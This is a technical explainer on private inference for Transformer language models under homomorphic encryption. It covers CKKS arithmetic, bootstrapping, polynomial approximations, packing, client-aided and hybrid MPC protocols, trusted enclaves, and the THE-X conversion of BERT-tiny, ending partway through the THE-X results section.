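# Running Pre-trained Transformers on Homomorphically Encrypted Data

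## What a Transformer computes and what encrypted arithmetic allows

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. Cryptographers call a scheme "fully" homomorphic (FHE) when the calculation can be of any length. The Transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models, including BERT, a Google family that classifies text, and Llama, a Meta family that generates it. Running a Transformer under HE would let someone send a private text to a company's model and get the answer back while the company's machines handled only ciphertext, or encrypted data. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who wants a model to summarise a patient's history without showing it to the model's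 provider.

Running a pre-trained Transformer on encrypted data requires rewriting its computation in the few operations that the encryption supports. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues) credits *THE-X* (2022) as the first system to run Transformer inference with HE. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running a 128-token encrypted prompt through all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. That is fast for encrypted inference but very slow compared with inference on unencrypted data. *Cheddar* (Kim, Choi and Ahn, 2024) puts the general slowdown from FHE at two to six orders of magnitude.

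The client holds the text and the secret key. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, encrypts those numbers and sends them to the server with the public "evaluation keys" that the server needs for its arithmetic. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted, but everything it computes from the prompt stays encrypted until the client decrypts the final result. The server therefore multiplies encrypted data by known numbers in some steps and by other encrypted data in others, and this difference considerably affects how much computation is needed.

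### One Transformer block

BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, represents each token as 768 numbers, so a text of 128 tokens becomes a matrix X with 128 rows and 768 columns. Each block takes a matrix of this shape and returns another, which is the input to the next block. BERT-base has 12 blocks and Llama-3-8B has 32.

Each block has two halves. In the first, attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares every query with every key, and uses the resulting scores to mix the values, so that each token picks up information from the others. BERT-base does this 12 times in parallel, in "heads" that work with 64 numbers per token. The second half, the feed-forward layer, treats each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, bends each one with a nonlinear function and shrinks the list back to 768. The operations run in this order, with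 the sizes from Moon and colleagues:

| Step | Formula | Size in BERT-base | Kind of work under encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V | 128×768 by 768×768, three times | Linear, known weights |
| Score matrix | S = QKᵀ / √64 | 12 heads, 128×64 by 64×128 | Two encrypted operands |
| Softmax | exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) along each row | 12 matrices of 128×128 | Not a polynomial |
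| Value product | softmax(S) · V | 12 heads, 128×128 by 128×64 | Two encrypted operands |
| Output projection | joined heads times W_O | 128×768 by 768×768 | Linear, known weights |
| Add the block's input, then normalise | γ(x − μ)/σ + β | 128 rows of 768 | Addition, squares of encrypted data, inverse square root |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | XW₁ + b₁ | 128×768 by 768×3,072 | Linear, known weights |
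| GELU | x · Φ(x) | 128×3,072 values | Not a polynomial |
| Feed-forward, second matrix | XW₂ + b₂ | 128×3,072 by 3,072×768 | Linear, known weights |
| Add, then normalise again | as above | 128 rows of 768 | as above |

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the normalisation step, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a row, while γ and β are trained weights. Φ in GELU is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, so GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

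Llama uses the same kinds of operations in a different arrangement. It normalises before each half of the block instead of after, using RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the row and skips the mean. Its feed-forward layer computes two expanded copies of each token, applies SiLU (x divided by 1 + e⁻ˣ, similar to GELU) to one of them and multiplies the two copies entry by entry. This adds a third place where encrypted data is multiplied by encrypted data. The layer is also much wider. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,096 numbers per token for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, expanding to 11,008 in the former and 14,336 in the latter.

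### How CKKS stores and encrypts numbers

Most encrypted Transformers use CKKS, the scheme introduced in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. Encryption needs some random noise for security. Real-world numbers already carry measurement and rounding errors, so CKKS treats this noise as one more rounding error, provided it stays below the digits that matter.

A CKKS ciphertext holds a vector of numbers, and each position in the vector is called a slot. To encode a vector, the client multiplies every entry by a large scaling factor Δ, finds a polynomial that takes the resulting values at a fixed set of complex points, and rounds the polynomial's coefficients to integers. A polynomial with N coefficients is determined by its values at N points, but it gives only N/2 slots because the values at half of the points are complex conjugates of the values at the other half.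 The ring degree N is typically 65,536, which gives 32,768 slots that each hold one complex number. Park and colleagues use a variant with 65,536 real slots instead. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so one polynomial operation acts on every slot at once.

To encrypt an encoded polynomial m, the client draws a random polynomial a and a small random error e and computes

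b = −a·s + m + e,

where s is the secret key and all coefficients wrap around at a very large number Q, the modulus. The ciphertext is the pair (b, a). Whoever has s computes b + a·s and gets m + e. Whoever lacks it faces the ring learning-with-errors problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible at suitable sizes. Decryption never removes e. With Δ between 2⁴⁸ and 2⁵⁵, the range in Kim and colleagues' main parameter set, e disturbs only the last digits of the scaled values.

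### Adding, multiplying and rotating

Adding two ciphertexts adds their encrypted values slot by slot and takes little computation. Plaintext-ciphertext multiplication, which the server uses for model weights, also works slot by slot. The server encodes the weights as a polynomial and multiplies both polynomials in the ciphertext by it.

Ciphertext-ciphertext multiplication is harder. Multiplying b₁ + a₁s by b₂ + a₂s gives

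b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)·s + a₁a₂·s²,

which is three polynomials instead of two, and the last belongs to s² instead of s. The server folds the three back into a normal pair with an evaluation key, essentially an encryption of s² under s. Cryptographers call this step key switching. Rotation, which shifts the contents of all slots cyclically by a chosen distance, needs it too. Replacing X with a suitable power of X in both polynomials permutes the evaluation points and so moves the slots, but the result then belongs to a permuted secret, and a key switch brings it back to s. Kim and colleagues note that every rotation distance needs its own evaluation key. According to Lim and colleagues, rotations and ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications are the most expensive operations after bootstrapping, and key switching is the reason for both.

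### Levels and bootstrapping

Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. At a scale of 100, which *Notes on Lattices, Homomorphic Encryption, and CKKS* (2022) uses, 1.23 becomes 123 and 4.56 becomes 456. Their product is 56,088, at a scale of 10,000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 561, which represents 5.61 at the original scale, while the true product is 5.6088. CKKS does the same with encrypted numbers. A multiplication changes the scale from Δ to Δ². To bring it back down, a rescaling operation divides the ciphertext by one factor of the modulus and moves it from level ℓ to level ℓ − 1, as *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) describes.

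The modulus thus limits how many multiplications can be done in sequence. It starts as a product of many factors, each about the size of Δ, and each successive multiplication removes one factor, or level. Multiplications done in parallel use the same level: x₁·x₂ and x₃·x₄ together use one, and multiplying their results uses a second. The multiplicative depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of successive multiplications. Without rescaling, the encrypted numbers would double in length at each step of the chain, and the length of the modulus would have to grow exponentially with depth. Cheon and colleagues reduced this to linear growth, which is a large part of why the scheme is usable.

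The server cannot simply add more levels, because security limits the size of the modulus for a given ring degree. At N = 65,536 and the usual 128-bit security level, Moon and colleagues have 13 levels before a ciphertext must be refreshed.

Bootstrapping restores a ciphertext's levels without decrypting it. The idea comes from Craig Gentry's 2009 scheme, the first fully homomorphic one, in which the server runs the decryption formula under encryption. In CKKS, the server takes a pair (b, a) with no levels left, whose coefficients wrap around at a small modulus q₀, and treats it as a pair modulo a much larger number. Decryption would now give m plus an unknown multiple of q₀, because the coefficients no longer wrap around at q₀. The server then moves the polynomial's coefficients into slots, removes the multiple of q₀, and moves the coefficients back. To remove the multiple approximately,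 it evaluates a polynomial that stands in for a sine wave with period q₀. A sine wave works because adding a whole multiple of q₀ doesn't change its value, and it is almost a straight line near zero.

Bootstrapping itself uses levels. Kim and colleagues raise a ciphertext to a modulus of 54 prime factors, with two primes per level, and have 24 factors left when the bootstrap ends, so more than half of the restored budget goes to the bootstrap itself. Bootstrapping all 32,768 slots takes them 48.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a Transformer needs many bootstraps. In Moon and colleagues' BERT-base run, bootstrapping took about 54% of a total of 10.4 minutes. Park and colleagues point out that the standard procedure expects every slot to lie between −1 and 1, and that its precision falls quickly outside that range.

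Each of these operations except plain addition introduces new error, from rounding, key switching or the approximate sine. Cheon and colleagues proved that the product of d numbers is at most one bit less precise than in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A bigger problem is that the error has a fixed absolute size, as in fixed-point arithmetic, so small values lose more relative precision. An error of 2⁻¹², about 0.00024, makes a slot holding 0.0001 useless. Softmax produces many such small values, and Lim and colleagues warn that noise can obscure them.

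Language models seem to tolerate CKKS errors quite well. Park and colleagues simulated these errors in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. At 12 bits of precision, neither model's perplexity changed. At 9 bits, Llama-3-8B's rose from 6.13 to 6.33. They ran the simulation on unencrypted data, so it can help in choosing a precision target but doesn't show that an encrypted run would meet it.

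### Functions that are not polynomials

A server that can only add and multiply can compute only polynomials. GELU, SiLU, the exponential and division in softmax, and the inverse square root in normalisation are not polynomials. Softmax implementations also commonly subtract the largest score in a row before taking exponentials, to keep the results from growing too large, and a text generator may pick the most likely next token. Both steps require comparisons, which are step functions that polynomials approximate poorly. Moon and colleagues argue that finding the true maximum of an encrypted row would take many encrypted comparisons. Fan and colleagues instead subtract a constant that they measured in advance.

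The usual remedy is to replace the function with a polynomial that stays close to it on a limited interval. Evaluating the polynomial uses multiplicative depth. Squaring doubles the degree, so x², x⁴ and x⁸ use one, two and three levels. In general, a polynomial of degree d uses log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up, so degree 7 needs three levels and degree 127 needs seven. With the best-known evaluation method, the number of ciphertext-ciphertext multiplications grows roughly as the square root of the degree. A wider interval or a smaller permitted error generally requires a higher degree.

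These numbers are large compared with a budget of 13 levels. Moon and colleagues approximate GELU by feeding a polynomial of degree 31 into one of degree 27, which takes ten levels. Their softmax takes 30, without the initial exponential. Adding one level for each of the six consecutive matrix products in a block brings the total to 46, not counting the two normalisations. Over BERT-base's 12 blocks, that makes more than 550 levels. A server working alone has to bootstrap repeatedly to evaluate a chain this long. The alternative is to shorten the chain, either by changing the model or by letting the client compute part of it.

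### Matrix products need sums across slots

Matrix multiplication uses only additions and multiplications, which CKKS supports, but CKKS applies them slot by slot, while each entry of a matrix product is a sum across many slots. With two encrypted vectors of length four, one multiplication gives the four products, each in its own slot. To add them up, the server rotates the ciphertext by two slots and adds it to the original, then rotates the result by one and adds again. For vectors of length 1,024, computing one entry of the product this way takes ten rotations.

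A better method works along the diagonals of the weight matrix. For a 3×3 matrix A and an encrypted vector x = (x₀, x₁, x₂), the server computes

(a₀₀, a₁₁, a₂₂) ⊙ (x₀, x₁, x₂) + (a₀₁, a₁₂, a₂₀) ⊙ (x₁, x₂, x₀) + (a₀₂, a₁₀, a₂₁) ⊙ (x₂, x₀, x₁),

where ⊙ means slot-by-slot multiplication. The first slot of the sum is a₀₀x₀ + a₀₁x₁ + a₀₂x₂, as it should be, and the other two slots are right as well. The whole product uses one level and two rotations. In general a matrix of width D takes D − 1 rotations in this basic form: 767 for BERT-base and 4,095 for Llama, though reusing some of the rotations reduces the count to the order of √D.

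This works because the server knows A and can lay out its diagonals beforehand. When computing the score matrix and the value product, the server knows neither factor, so it must rearrange encrypted matrices with further rotations and with masks (multiplications by zeros and ones that select slots). The masks also use up levels.

The 128×768 input holds 98,304 values, which exactly fill three ciphertexts of 32,768 slots. However, 768 does not divide 32,768, so if the input were written row by row, the first ciphertext would hold 42 complete tokens and the first 512 numbers of the 43rd. The 12 score matrices fill six ciphertexts, and the expanded feed-forward layer fills twelve. For Llama-3-8B, the corresponding input fills 16 ciphertexts and the expanded layer fills 56. Each ciphertext consists of two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients with 54 primes of 32 bits, and takes up about 28 megabytes.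 The numbers it encrypts would take up about 65 kilobytes in half precision.

Layouts often use more ciphertexts than the minimum to save computation elsewhere. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) pad each 768-number token to 1,024 and store four copies of it, so eight tokens fill a ciphertext and their 103-token DNA prompt takes 13. Layouts can also use fewer ciphertexts by storing a second real number in the imaginary part of each slot. The packing, the rule for which entry goes in which slot, greatly affects the amount of computation. For the query, key and value projections of one BERT-base layer, Moon and colleagues count 180 key switches with their own packing and 3,538,944 with that of an earlier system, NEXUS. This comparison is for a single input, whereas NEXUS is designed for throughput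 over many.

Which of the two difficulties dominates depends on the model and the implementation. Bootstrapping, which depth makes necessary, took the most time in the BERT-base run. When Fan and colleagues applied the same style of packing to Llama-3-8B, the matrix products took 45 of the 59 seconds for one layer, and the nonlinear functions took about five. Most of the time for the products with known weights went into converting those weights into plaintext polynomials, not into rotations. In the BERT design, this conversion was assumed to be done beforehand.

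### Why not a scheme built for lookup tables

Another family of schemes, TFHE and its relatives, deals with the first difficulty directly. These schemes encrypt small integers, and their form of bootstrapping applies a lookup table to the encrypted integer while it cleans up the noise. This makes a step function or a maximum no harder to compute than a smooth curve, and depth is no longer a constraint. However, implementations of these schemes offer little packing, and a Transformer block has to push hundreds of thousands of values through large matrix products, where processing 32,768 slots at a time helps most. Kim and colleagues describe CKKS as the FHE scheme with the highest throughput, and Lim and colleagues call it the main one in machine learning.

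The preference for CKKS has been tested less directly on Transformers than its popularity might suggest. Galanopoulos and colleagues considered two TFHE software packages, TFHE-rs and Concrete ML, but stayed with CKKS. They based the choice on documentation, without comparing speeds on their own model, and they say it does not make CKKS the only workable scheme. In Concrete ML's documented method for language models, the server computes only the linear layers under encryption, and the client handles attention and the activation functions.

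## Deciding who does which part of the computation

A server that runs the whole model alone has to bootstrap repeatedly. It can instead send an intermediate value to the client, who decrypts and re-encrypts it, producing a fresh ciphertext with all its levels restored. This avoids bootstrapping but uses the network, requires work from the client and may reveal information the model's owner wants to hide. This choice comes first when converting a model because it determines which functions need a polynomial replacement.

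### The server does everything

In a non-interactive protocol, the client sends an encrypted input, waits, and decrypts the result. The client learns only the output. Zhang, Yang and colleagues present one such protocol, NEXUS, in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive*. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, NEXUS transfers 164 megabytes per text, which takes about 13 seconds at 100 megabits per second.

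That figure is an average over 128 texts sent together, all of which must come from the same client. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking the Layer Barrier* that texts from different users cannot share a ciphertext because each user has a different key. Before processing any input, the NEXUS server sends the client its weights W, encrypted under the server's own key. The client multiplies them by a random matrix U, adds a second layer of encryption under its own key, and returns the result. The server removes the first layer, which leaves UW encrypted under the client's key. To submit an input A, the client sends A − U, which looks random. The server multiplies this by W in ordinary arithmetic and adds the encrypted UW, which gives an encryption of AW. The client needs a fresh U for each batch, since reusing one would reveal the difference between two inputs.

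This arrangement suits slow networks and weak clients. Zhang and colleagues give hospital diagnosis as an example of work that can wait, and the client's computer is free for other tasks in the meantime. A chatbot would need one exchange per token if the client picked each next token itself.

The drawback is the error in the approximated nonlinear functions. When Xu and colleagues ran the open-source NEXUS code, they found relative errors of up to 297% in these functions. Zhang and colleagues report average absolute errors below 0.001, and accuracy within half a percentage point of the unencrypted model on three BERT tasks. Both findings can be true, because a small absolute error is a large relative error when the correct value is close to zero.

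### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

A server working alone has much less to compute if part of the prompt is not secret. Park and colleagues run Llama-2-7B on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted. A client could send a long public document and general instructions unencrypted, followed by the confidential details in encrypted form.

Putting the public tokens first matters because each Llama token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The 3,968 public tokens therefore don't depend on the private ones, so the server can process them at normal speed and store their keys and values unencrypted. If a private token came in the middle of the prompt, every later token would depend on it, and the server would have to process those under encryption too.

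For each private token, the server compares an encrypted query with all the keys. Multiplying an encrypted query by a public key is a plaintext-ciphertext product, which takes relatively little compute. The resulting score must stay encrypted because it depends on the private token. A query in one head has 128 numbers, so a server that could read its scores against 128 independent public keys could solve for the whole query.

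As a result, the amount of encrypted data grows with the whole prompt even though the number of private tokens is fixed. In each layer, the 32 heads produce about 16.3 million scores between queries from private tokens and keys from public tokens. These scores fill at least 248 ciphertexts of 65,536 slots, while the scores among the private tokens fill eight. Park and colleagues therefore designed the part of attention that uses keys from public tokens to need almost no bootstrapping. If all 4,096 tokens were private, the scores would fill 8,192 ciphertexts, and all of them would come from the more compute-intensive ciphertext-ciphertext products.

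### The client computes the nonlinear functions

In a client-aided protocol, the server sends the client encrypted values, such as the input to GELU. The client decrypts them, applies the exact function, encrypts the result and sends it back. Galanopoulos and colleagues name two advantages: each return resets the multiplicative depth, and the exact function accepts any input, so nobody has to measure input ranges beforehand. THE-X also sends some values back to its client. The 393,216 GELU evaluations per BERT-base layer are light work. Decrypting, encrypting and sending twelve full ciphertexts each way take more.

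The disadvantage is that the client sees the intermediate values and can work out the weights from them. If it computes both the normalisation and the GELU, it knows the matrix X that it sends back to the server, and it then receives XW₁ + b₁. Each token supplies one row of known inputs and outputs. With 769 independent rows, the client can solve for W₁ and b₁ up to the small CKKS error, and seven texts of 128 tokens supply 896 rows. A company that sells access to a secret model could hardly accept this. With openly published weights such as Llama's, there is nothing to steal, and the arrangement suits a client with a good connection but no machine big enough to run the model.

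### Matrices under HE, nonlinear functions on secret shares

Hybrid protocols hide the intermediate values from both sides. They combine HE with secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute together by exchanging messages without seeing each other's inputs. The main tool is secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it.

Suppose the server holds an encryption of 5, and all numbers wrap around at 100. The server picks a random mask, say 83, adds it under encryption and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it to get 88. The server keeps 17, which is −83 modulo 100. The two shares, 88 and 17, add up to 105, which wraps around to 5. The client can't work out the 5 from its share because it doesn't know the mask, and the server has decrypted nothing.

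The parties then compute the nonlinear function on their shares. Each can add shares without contacting the other, but multiplication takes an exchange. In the method that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, describe, the parties already hold shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which look random, and use

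xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

to compute shares of the product. Comparisons rely on oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party receives one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. Finally the client encrypts its share of the result and the server adds its own share to the ciphertext. Pang, Zhu and colleagues, in *BOLT*, note that this resets the noise without bootstrapping.

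The handover is easy to get wrong. An earlier system, MP2ML, made the mask by drawing random numbers for the slots and applying the CKKS encoding to them, and other systems adopted the same method. Xu and colleagues showed that the encoded coefficients cluster around zero. At a ring degree of 8,192, most have a magnitude below about 1/700 of the modulus, so the mask cannot hide the leading digits of a large value, and the client could learn something about the weights. Xu and colleagues' own system, BLB, draws the mask's coefficients uniformly at random instead.

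The hybrids differ mainly in how much they leave to MPC. Iron (2022) uses HE for products with known weights but also needs MPC for products of two encrypted matrices. BOLT does all the matrix products under HE. BumbleBee uses HE inside the nonlinear functions as well. Xu and colleagues found that over 80% of BumbleBee's traffic still came from handovers and from truncation, which cuts a fixed-point number back to its original length after a multiplication. Under MPC, the parties must exchange messages for every truncation.

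BLB reduces both by combining operations across layer boundaries. It joins the last steps of the normalisation, the first feed-forward matrix and the first steps of GELU into one encrypted calculation, so that a BERT layer consists of five such blocks. BOLT and BumbleBee use BFV, an HE scheme for exact integers, whereas BLB uses CKKS because its rescaling operation truncates values without any messages.

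### How much data the protocols exchange

All the figures in this table are for BERT-base with 128 input tokens.

| System | Data exchanged per text | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 281 GB | Pang and colleagues, own implementation |
| Iron | 76.5 GB | Xu and colleagues, quoting Iron's paper |
| BOLT | 59.6 GB in 10,509 rounds | Zhang and colleagues, quoting BOLT's paper |
| BOLT | 63.6 GB | Xu and colleagues, rerun |
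| BumbleBee | 5.8 GB | Xu and colleagues, rerun |
| BLB | 3.0 GB | Xu and colleagues |
| EncFormer | 2.2 GB, without handovers | Zhu and colleagues |
| NEXUS (HE only) | 0.164 GB, average over 128 texts | Zhang and colleagues |

The two figures for Iron differ almost fourfold, so comparisons between papers are rough. For GPT2-base with 64 tokens, BLB exchanges 1.5 GB and EncFormer 1.0 GB. For BERT-large with 128 tokens, BLB exchanges 7.8 GB and EncFormer 5.8 GB.

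EncFormer's lead over BLB may be smaller than it appears from these numbers, and might even disappear. BLB's total includes the ciphertexts sent at handovers, while EncFormer's leaves them out. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these ciphertexts would add only 0.2 GB for BERT-base, but they assume 256 kilobytes per ciphertext. The ciphertexts in their own handover benchmark average three to five megabytes, though that benchmark uses a larger ring degree than most of their pipeline. EncFormer also saves traffic by replacing softmax and layer normalisation with functions that need fewer messages, which requires retraining the model for each task. BLB uses public models without retraining.

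On a slow connection, traffic matters more than computing power. At 100 megabits per second, sending BOLT's 59.6 GB takes 79 minutes, and 10,509 round trips of 80 milliseconds add 14 more. Xu and colleagues simulated such a connection and found that a graphics processor cut BOLT's time only from 130 minutes to 123. BLB with a graphics processor took 2.5 minutes on a local network (1 gigabit per second, 0.3 milliseconds) and 13.2 minutes on the slow connection. Reducing traffic can increase the total time on a fast network. Without a graphics processor, for example, BLB took 6.1 minutes on the local network and BumbleBee took 5.0, but on the slow connection BLB took 17.2 minutes and BumbleBee took 22.1.

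Zhu and colleagues also compared their hybrid, EncFormer, with HE-only systems, using the same HE software for all of them. On BERT-base, EncFormer took 3.0 minutes on the local network and 3.6 on the slow connection, while the HE-only systems THOR and Powerformer took 10.4 and 5.7. The hybrid's speed advantage on slow networks may depend on the MPC library, because this comparison used a different one from the main experiments. In the main experiments, EncFormer took 8.9 minutes on the slow connection, longer than Powerformer's 5.7, even though the HE software was much faster.

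I expect hybrids to work best between two organisations with a fast link, when the weights must stay secret and the client has a capable server of its own. Pang, Xu, Zhu and their respective colleagues all assume that both parties follow the protocol but may try to learn more from the messages they receive. They also assume that the client knows the model's architecture.

### Servers that might collude

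A client that cannot stay online can split its input into shares and send them to two or three servers, which run the MPC among themselves. *FuseFSS* (2026) presents a two-server protocol of this kind. Xu and colleagues tested MPCFormer, a three-party system, and found that it exchanged 12.1 GB for BERT-base with 128 tokens, which is a lot for a home connection but manageable between data centres.

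Such a protocol is private only if the servers don't collude. In the example above, the servers holding 88 and 17 could recover the 5 by adding their shares. Park and colleagues consider this assumption a major drawback of MPC. It is hard to justify when one company runs all the servers, or when one government can order all of them to hand over their shares. With HE alone, as Fan and colleagues note, the servers keep no shares. They hold only ciphertexts and public keys, so they learn nothing more by pooling them.

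*FuseFSS* also points out that a provider has a harder time detecting abuse when it cannot read prompts, a problem that affects all these protocols. It suggests access control, limits on the number of queries, and checks on outputs when the system reveals them. With HE alone, only the client can decrypt the output, so the provider cannot check it without the client's help.

### A trusted processor beside the encrypted computation

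A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that the computer's operating system and owner are not supposed to be able to read. Before sending any secrets, the client performs attestation, which means checking a signed report on the code running inside the enclave.

*Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses such an enclave, located in the provider's own machine, roughly as a client-aided protocol uses the client. Graphics processors outside the enclave compute the projections and feed-forward matrix multiplications under CKKS. The enclave, on the main processor, handles the nonlinear functions and the stored attention keys and values, and refreshes ciphertexts by decrypting and re-encrypting them. The client can go offline, and the graphics processors and their software handle only ciphertexts. However, the client has to trust the enclave, which has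 access to the private text.

A variant called Bifrost+ processes the whole prompt inside the enclave and uses HE only while generating the output. Chen and colleagues report that this cut the time to the first output token by a factor of 15 to 46 on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Much of this gain presumably comes from not using HE on the prompt.

A provider may not need HE at all, because some recent graphics processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode that lets the whole model run inside trusted hardware on ordinary numbers. The model needs no polynomial approximations or retraining, and the slowdown is usually small enough to express in percent. Zhu and colleagues measured 4.5 milliseconds for unencrypted BERT-base on an A100, and their hybrid was roughly 30,000 times slower.

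With trusted hardware, the client has to trust the chip maker, which controls the signing keys used for attestation. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing timing, power use or memory access. HE protects the prompt even from someone with full control of the server, as long as the client keeps its key safe and the underlying mathematical problem stays hard. Trusted hardware may be enough for a client worried about curious employees or a stolen database, but not for one worried about a government that could pressure the chip maker.

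## Converting a small model from start to finish: the THE-X workflow

In *THE-X*, the client computes ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and the server does the rest. Tianyu Chen, Hangbo Bao and colleagues at Beihang University and Microsoft published the system, the first of its kind, in May 2022. Hao, Li and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time in *Iron*. In *Transformer-based Language Models and Homomorphic Encryption*, Rovida and Leporati (2024) call their later system the first BERT circuit based on HE. Unlike THE-X, it does everything between encryption and decryption on the server.

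The THE-X team converted BERT-tiny, which has two blocks, two attention heads and 128 numbers per token.

### The order of the replacements

The workflow starts from a pre-trained model and labelled examples for one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. A BERT model needs some further training on such examples, called fine-tuning, before it can do the task at all. The team fits the replacements around this step:

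1. Replace GELU with ReLU, and replace softmax with a formula that contains a small trained network.
2. Fine-tune the altered model on the task while keeping the small network fixed.
3. Put a simple substitute next to each layer normalisation. Freeze everything else, run the task's examples through the model, and train each substitute to reproduce the output of the original beside it.
4. Delete the original normalisations.
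5. Convert the model for HE software, here a research tool from Intel called HE Transformer.

Training a simple component to imitate a more complicated one, as in step 3, is called distillation. The loss is the squared difference between the two outputs, summed over all the normalisations in the model.

The conversion also requires some smaller changes. The team removes the pooler, a layer between the last block and the classifier, because it uses the non-polynomial function tanh. They build the division by √d into the query weights so that it doesn't take a level of its own, and rewrite the linear layers as convolutions because the Intel software had no ordinary dense layer. Since fine-tuning changes the weights, the model's owner needs a separate converted copy for each task.

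To use the converted model, the client encrypts the embeddings (the list of numbers for each token) and sends them to the server. The protocol is client-aided, with an exchange between the server and client for every ReLU, so the server never has to bootstrap.

Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues introduced this exchange in *nGraph-HE2* (2019), a version of the Intel software, and found that three levels were enough for the image classifier MobileNetV2. A Transformer needs more because the values (the V matrix) never pass through softmax, so they miss the exchange there. Between one feed-forward ReLU and the next, they go through seven multiplications in a row: the second feed-forward matrix, a normalisation, the value projection, the product with the attention weights, the output projection, another normalisation and the first feed-forward matrix. The THE-X team tried ring degrees from 1,024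 to 16,384, and Boemer and colleagues list eight levels for a degree of 16,384 at 128-bit security.

### ReLU instead of GELU

The two functions differ by at most about 0.17, at inputs near 0.75 and −0.75. For inputs above 3 or below −3, they differ by less than 0.005.

Replacing GELU with ReLU still leaves a function that is hard to compute on encrypted data, because ReLU requires a comparison. A client that holds the decrypted number can compute GELU exactly just as easily. The replacement therefore gains little in THE-X as built, except perhaps compatibility with the Intel software. It would help if an MPC protocol took over the client's part, because comparisons are much more efficient than GELU in MPC. Hao and colleagues suggest that their protocols could strengthen THE-X in this way.

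THE-X fine-tunes the model after replacing GELU with ReLU, so the weights can adjust to the change, and the average loss of accuracy was only 0.25 points. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) calls this replacement "not accurate enough", which is a reasonable concern for a model that is not retrained, because an error of 0.17 could add up over many layers.

### A formula instead of softmax

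The team considered two known alternatives and rejected both. A Taylor series replaces the exponential but leaves the division, and a softmax-free form of attention had no bound on its error at full scale. Instead they used this formula for a row of scores x:

S(xᵢ) = xᵢ · T( Σⱼ ReLU((xⱼ/2 + 1)³) )

The cube replaces the exponential. Both equal 1 at a score of 0. At 2, the cube is 8 and the exponential is 7.4, and at 3 they are 15.6 and 20.1. Below −2 the cube is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. T, a small neural network, replaces the division by estimating the reciprocal of the sum. The ReLU requires another exchange with the client.

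The printed formula cannot closely approximate softmax, because it multiplies the reciprocal by the score instead of by the score's exponential. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cubes add up to 12.4, so even with a perfect reciprocal the formula gives 0.16, 0.08 and 0, which add up to 0.24 instead of 1. A negative score would get a negative weight. If the cube also replaces the score in front, the weights become 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, which are close to softmax's.

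The reported training loss also suggests that a cube is missing from the printed formula. The team trained T on random scores between −3 and 3 to match exact softmax values, for 100,000 steps until the mean squared error fell to 10⁻⁶. For rows of 128 scores spread evenly over that interval, the error is about 10⁻⁴ with xᵢ in front, however good T is, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with xᵢ³. The accuracy results can't show which formula was used, because fine-tuning adapts the model to whatever function replaces softmax.

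The description of T as a "three-layer linear neural network" is also puzzling. Consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single one, so such a T could only compute a straight line, a·s + b, while the reciprocal 1/s is a curve. The error would be small on the random training rows, where the sum for 128 evenly spread scores averages about 417 and usually stays within about 50 of that. Over that range, a line matches the curve to within one or two percent. Real texts vary more, and ten tokens with similar scores would give a sum of about 33, for which the same line returns roughly 0.005 when the true reciprocal is 0.03. If T did contain nonlinear steps between its layers, each would need a further exchange with the client, and the published algorithm lists none.

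### Normalisation without the variance

The substitute for layer normalisation applies only a scale and a shift, x · γ + β, with newly trained values for γ and β, and doesn't compute the mean or standard deviation. It takes one multiplication by known numbers and no exchange with the client.

The substitute doesn't compute each token's mean and variance, so it has to assume that they are roughly the same for every token. Real normalisation turns both (1, −1) and (2, −2) into (1, −1), apart from the trained scale and shift. A substitute fitted to inputs like (1, −1) leaves (2, −2) unchanged. Real normalisation usually stops such differences from growing from block to block. The team, whose model had only two layers, warns that the substitute's error tends to accumulate in models with many layers.

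Rovida and Leporati used a similar shortcut on another copy of BERT-tiny. They recorded typical means and standard deviations on the training data and used them as constants in the formula, without training anything. On SST-2, the film review task, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.5%. The trained substitute in THE-X lost 0.23 points on the same task. Distillation may explain part of the difference, but so may the different copies of the model and the THE-X team's fine-tuning.

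### Results on BERT-tiny

The team tested the model on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, and on finding names in news text (CoNLL-2003). They replaced one component at a time to measure the loss from each, with negative numbers indicating gains.

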